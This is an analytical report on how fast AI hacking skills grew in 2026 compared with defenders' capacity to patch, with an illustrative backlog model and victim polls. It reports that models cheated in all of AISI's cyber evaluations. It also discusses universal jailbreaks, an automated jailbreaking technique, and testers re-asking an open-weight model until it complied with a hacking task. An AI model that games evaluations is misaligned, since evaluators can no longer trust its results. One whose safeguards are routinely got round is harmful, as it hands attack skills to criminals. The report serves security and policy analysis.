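| AISI, hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, hacking, late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, hacking, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR data, programming, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

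The recent estimates agree fairly well. AISI's February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than expected from the trend. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 on every attempt at five. AISI therefore could not determine how far ahead of the trend the two models were, or whether they had started a faster one.

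Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (the 90 percent interval is 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, so the index does not show that the models are equally far ahead of trend at finding flaws.

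All these rates depend on the test conditions. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without a limit, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. AISI's *Blog* reports that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. It also reports that models cheated in all of AISI's cyber evaluations, and any undetected cheating could inflate the results.

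The tests are also easier than many real attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task, in 6 of 10 attempts. But it started with access to the network, and there were no defenders to respond to alarms. AISI's doubling times therefore measure skill against undefended targets.

A developer's safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, delay people who want to use these skills for crime. Testers can measure that delay in hours too, by recording how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any forbidden request. Suppose experts need 10 hours to jailbreak a model that can do one-hour hacking tasks. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a successor released 9.4 months later could do four-hour tasks. Its safeguards would have to last at least 40 hours to keep attackers from getting more work per hour of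 effort than before.

There is much less evidence on how long safeguards last than on capability. In February 2026, AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does the searching, expert hours no longer measure the attacker's effort, and testers would have to count queries or money instead. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can also share it, and how long it keeps working then depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks it.

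For open-weight models, the delay is close to zero. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again until it complied. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

AISI's doubling times alone therefore cannot show that safeguards are losing ground. That would take repeated tests of successive models under the same conditions.

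### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The number of serious flaws that software makers disclose has jumped since April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

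The count rose by half from April to May, a pace that would double it every 1.7 months. This is not a reliable growth rate, because spending surged at the same time. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

Several results support that explanation. The security start-up AISLE showed eight models a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had presented as a Mythos discovery. All eight recognised it, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. Recognising a flaw is easier when the tester already knows which code to show the model, so this does not prove that small models could have found it in a whole operating system. But AISLE also reports finding all 12 vulnerabilities announced in the encryption library OpenSSL in January 2026, three months before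 Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview found little in the most heavily checked software. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save human time.

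Counting repairs is harder because a repair has several stages. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and release it, and then every user has to install it. A company usually announces a flaw in its own product when a patch is ready. Many of the 1,500 flaws disclosed in June therefore probably had patches already, and the spike partly reflects defenders' work. The remaining exposure depends on how many copies still run the old version.

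The later stages were overloaded before Mythos Preview appeared. Resilient Cyber reports that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, stopped accepting submissions in March 2026 because flaws were being found faster than they could be repaired. The same newsletter reports that a large company has a backlog of hundreds of thousands of flaws and repairs about 10 percent of them a month. At that rate, half of today's flaws would still be open after six and a half months. These figures are second-hand averages, and they don't measure how quickly companies fix their most dangerous flaws.

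The US National Vulnerability Database shows how misleading a backlog figure can be. Its staff add severity ratings and other details to reported flaws, and many companies use this information to decide what to patch first. The staff processed 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The agency that runs the database then moved about 29,000 unprocessed entries to a category called "Not Scheduled", which cut the visible backlog from more than 33,000 to about 4,000.

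### Exploitation and patching

The third pair compares how long attackers take to exploit a disclosed flaw with how long defenders take to install the patch. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the median time from disclosure to exploitation as 771 days in 2018, 84 days in 2021 and about 6 days in 2023. That time halved every 11 months between 2018 and 2021, and every 6 months between 2021 and 2023. Defenders take 20 days on average to install a patch, according to the same newsletter.

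If patching took about 20 days throughout, attackers became faster than defenders sometime in 2022. That was before any language model could hack unaided, so AI did not cause the reversal. Large language models therefore cannot explain the whole fall in the time attackers took, from 771 days to 6.

The median also probably exaggerates the fall. It covers only the minority of flaws that attackers exploit. If the analysts group flaws by year of disclosure, the medians for recent years also leave out slow cases. Attackers may not exploit a flaw disclosed in 2023 until 2027, and a median calculated before then cannot include it.

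AI seems able to shorten the time further. MOAK, a system of five cooperating agents built on commercially available models, produced working exploits for 174 of 178 flaws from a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The flaws had become public after the models' training data ended. One exploit took 21 minutes. The test demonstrates speed more than inventiveness, because attackers had already exploited every flaw on the list.

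Many attacks begin before users can install a patch, so faster patching would not prevent them. Of the exploited flaws counted in 2026, 67.2 percent came under attack on or before the day they were disclosed, up from 16.1 percent in 2018. In those cases, users could only have limited the damage, for example by keeping the vulnerable program away from sensitive data, or relied on the software's maker to find the flaw first.

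### A worked backlog

A small calculation shows when a difference in growth rates turns into a backlog. All of its inputs are assumptions. An organisation finds 100 flaws a month at the start and can repair 200. Discoveries double every 5 months, close to the recent doubling times for hacking skill, and repair capacity doubles every 12. After *t* months,

flaws found per month = 100 × 2^(*t*/5)

repair capacity per month = 200 × 2^(*t*/12)

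The backlog starts to grow when the two are equal:

*t* = log₂(200/100) / (1/5 − 1/12) ≈ 8.6 months

| Month | Found per month | Repair capacity per month | Backlog | Months of work in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.6 | 328 | 328 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 528 | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 1,213 | 566 | 2,300 | 4 |
| 24 | 2,786 | 800 | 9,600 | 12 |

For more than eight months the organisation repairs every flaw it finds, so nothing seems wrong. The backlog is only two weeks' work at the end of the first year, but it reaches 12 months' work by the end of the second, even though repair capacity has doubled again.

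Automated repair can help by raising capacity once or by making it grow faster.

| Repair capacity | Backlog starts | Backlog at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 200, doubles every 12 months | Month 8.6 | 9,600 |
| Starts at 400, doubles every 12 months | Month 17.1 | 3,300 |
| Starts at 200, doubles every 8 months | Month 13.3 | 4,400 |
| Starts at 200, doubles every 6 months | Month 30 | 0 |
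| Starts at 200, doubles every 5 months | Never | 0 |

Hiring enough people to double the initial repair capacity delays the backlog by another 8.6 months. Preventing the backlog permanently requires repair to grow as fast as discovery.

The timing of automated repair matters even more. If it arrives after 12 months and capacity then doubles every 4 months, the backlog peaks at about 1,000 flaws in month 20 and disappears by month 25. If the same improvement arrives 6 months later, the backlog peaks at about 34,000 flaws in month 40.

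The calculation also assumes an endless supply of flaws, which no fixed piece of software has. If the organisation's code contained 10,000 flaws, the search would find the last one in month 19 or 20. The backlog would peak at about 3,400 and disappear soon after month 24, even with repair capacity doubling only every 12 months. Attackers would have an advantage for a little over a year. However, new code adds new flaws, and developers now write much more of it.

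The assumed rates may be wrong in either direction. A model that can do longer hacking tasks may not find flaws at a proportionally higher rate, and submissions to the CVE list in early 2026 were only about a third higher than a year earlier. The 12-month doubling time for repair may be too optimistic. If the vulnerability database's 45 percent gain came in one year, its capacity was doubling every 22 months, and cataloguing a flaw is easier than fixing it.

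### Which side gains first

People who expect attackers to gain, at least for a while, mostly point to how slowly organisations change. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned in Schneier on Security in October 2025 that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known. They said defenders can't rely on keeping the flaw's details secret either, because AI systems can work out an attack from little information. An attacking agent is useful even if its only advantage over a skilled person is that it is faster or can attack many more targets at once.

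The opposing argument is that defenders can look for flaws first. A software maker has the source code and can find and fix flaws before release. Project Glasswing's results give this some support. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of its penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. Both companies were partners in the programme, and neither claim comes from a controlled test.

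Mozilla also reported that Mythos Preview found no entirely new classes of flaw, which is encouraging because defenders already have remedies for the known classes. The curl result is also encouraging, because if repeated AI searches find almost nothing more in a well-maintained program, its defenders have found nearly all the flaws that current models can detect, as in the example with 10,000 flaws.

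A software maker's patch does not protect users who have not installed it. It can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. If a maker fixes ten times as many flaws, its customers have ten times as many to close on their own systems. Software without an active maintainer gets no patches, and much of the equipment in factories and hospitals is hard to take offline for an update.

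Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe four stages by which defenders might overcome this, though they call their account speculation. AI first helps specialists find flaws, and companies then make the search routine. Next, developers find and repair flaws automatically before release. Finally, organisations patch the software they run without waiting for its maker. That would remove much of the delay in the third pair, but they note that customers' own patches raise questions of correctness, compatibility and liability.

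The disagreement continues over open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to analyse the July intrusion. He argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

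Delangue is right that defenders can easily copy a good defence, but other steps take longer, as Papadatos points out. The two views are compatible if organisations differ widely in how quickly they can put defences in place. A company that controls its own code and updates its users automatically, as a browser maker does, may already be gaining on attackers, while a hospital with old equipment falls behind.

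### Looking for a surge in attacks

If attackers had gained a large advantage in 2026, more people should be suffering attacks. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults in June and September whether they had experienced a cyber incident, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports no detectable increase in the share who had. The June poll took place around the launch of Claude Fable 5, so the comparison covers that model's first months of availability.

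How small a rise the polls could have detected depends on their size and on how common incidents are. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), an earlier survey on the same Ipsos panel, covered 2,021 adults. As an illustration, suppose each of the two later polls was that large. The standard error of the difference between them would be

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/2,021 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/2,021)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares affected in June and September. With the 90 percent intervals that Epoch uses, and a requirement that the polls detect a real rise four times out of five, the rise has to be about 2.5 standard errors.

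| Assumed share affected in June | Smallest rise the polls would reliably detect | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 points | 37% |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 25% |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 16% |

Weighting the answers to match the population would somewhat increase the smallest rise the polls could detect. Under these assumptions, the polls are evidence against a doubling of attacks on ordinary people, but they could easily have missed an increase of 10 percent. A rise of 2.5 percentage points would amount to more than six million US adults.

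The polls may also have missed attacks on companies and governments. Someone whose data is stolen from an insurer may not find out for months, if ever. If the polls asked about the past year, the periods covered in June and September would share nine months, so a recent rise would hardly show. Any increase between the release of Mythos Preview in April and the June poll would also already be in the baseline.

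*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that evidence of how attackers use AI may become scarcer. Developers of closed models can see some misuse on their own systems, but not when criminals run open-weight models on their own computers. Polls of victims avoid that problem, so they become more useful as other sources weaken, especially if Epoch and Ipsos repeat them with the same questions.

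One possible reason there was no surge is that few criminals had access to the best hacking models, such as Mythos Preview. If so, the quiet months of 2026 are weak evidence of what will happen once similar models are available to anyone.

### The months before open-weight models catch up

Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put this lag at 6 to 7 months for hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached that much earlier. AISI had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

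The two estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the lag grew again between the summer and October. In AISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and almost seven months behind in the long simulated attacks, which are closer to real attacks but fewer in number. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI found a shorter average lag of four months across all subjects in 2026.

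Defenders may have more time after Mythos Preview than these averages suggest. With the usual lag, an open-weight model would match its April 2026 skills by November 2026. But Mythos Preview jumped about 7 months ahead of the trend. If open-weight developers stay on the older trend, they will reach the same level around June 2027. Given Epoch's interval for the size of the jump, the date could fall anywhere from January to December 2027. AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the April models.

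When they do, attacks will probably be cheaper as well as harder to monitor. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same attack would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. For someone who wants to try thousands of targets, the price may matter more than a few months' difference in skill.

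A lag of six and a half months is short compared with the time companies take to fix flaws. A company that closes 10 percent of its open flaws each month would still have half of them when open-weight models caught up. To close nine-tenths in that time, it would have to fix about 30 percent a month. A company that cannot do so would have to start with the flaws an outsider can reach, and restrict access to the systems it cannot patch in time.
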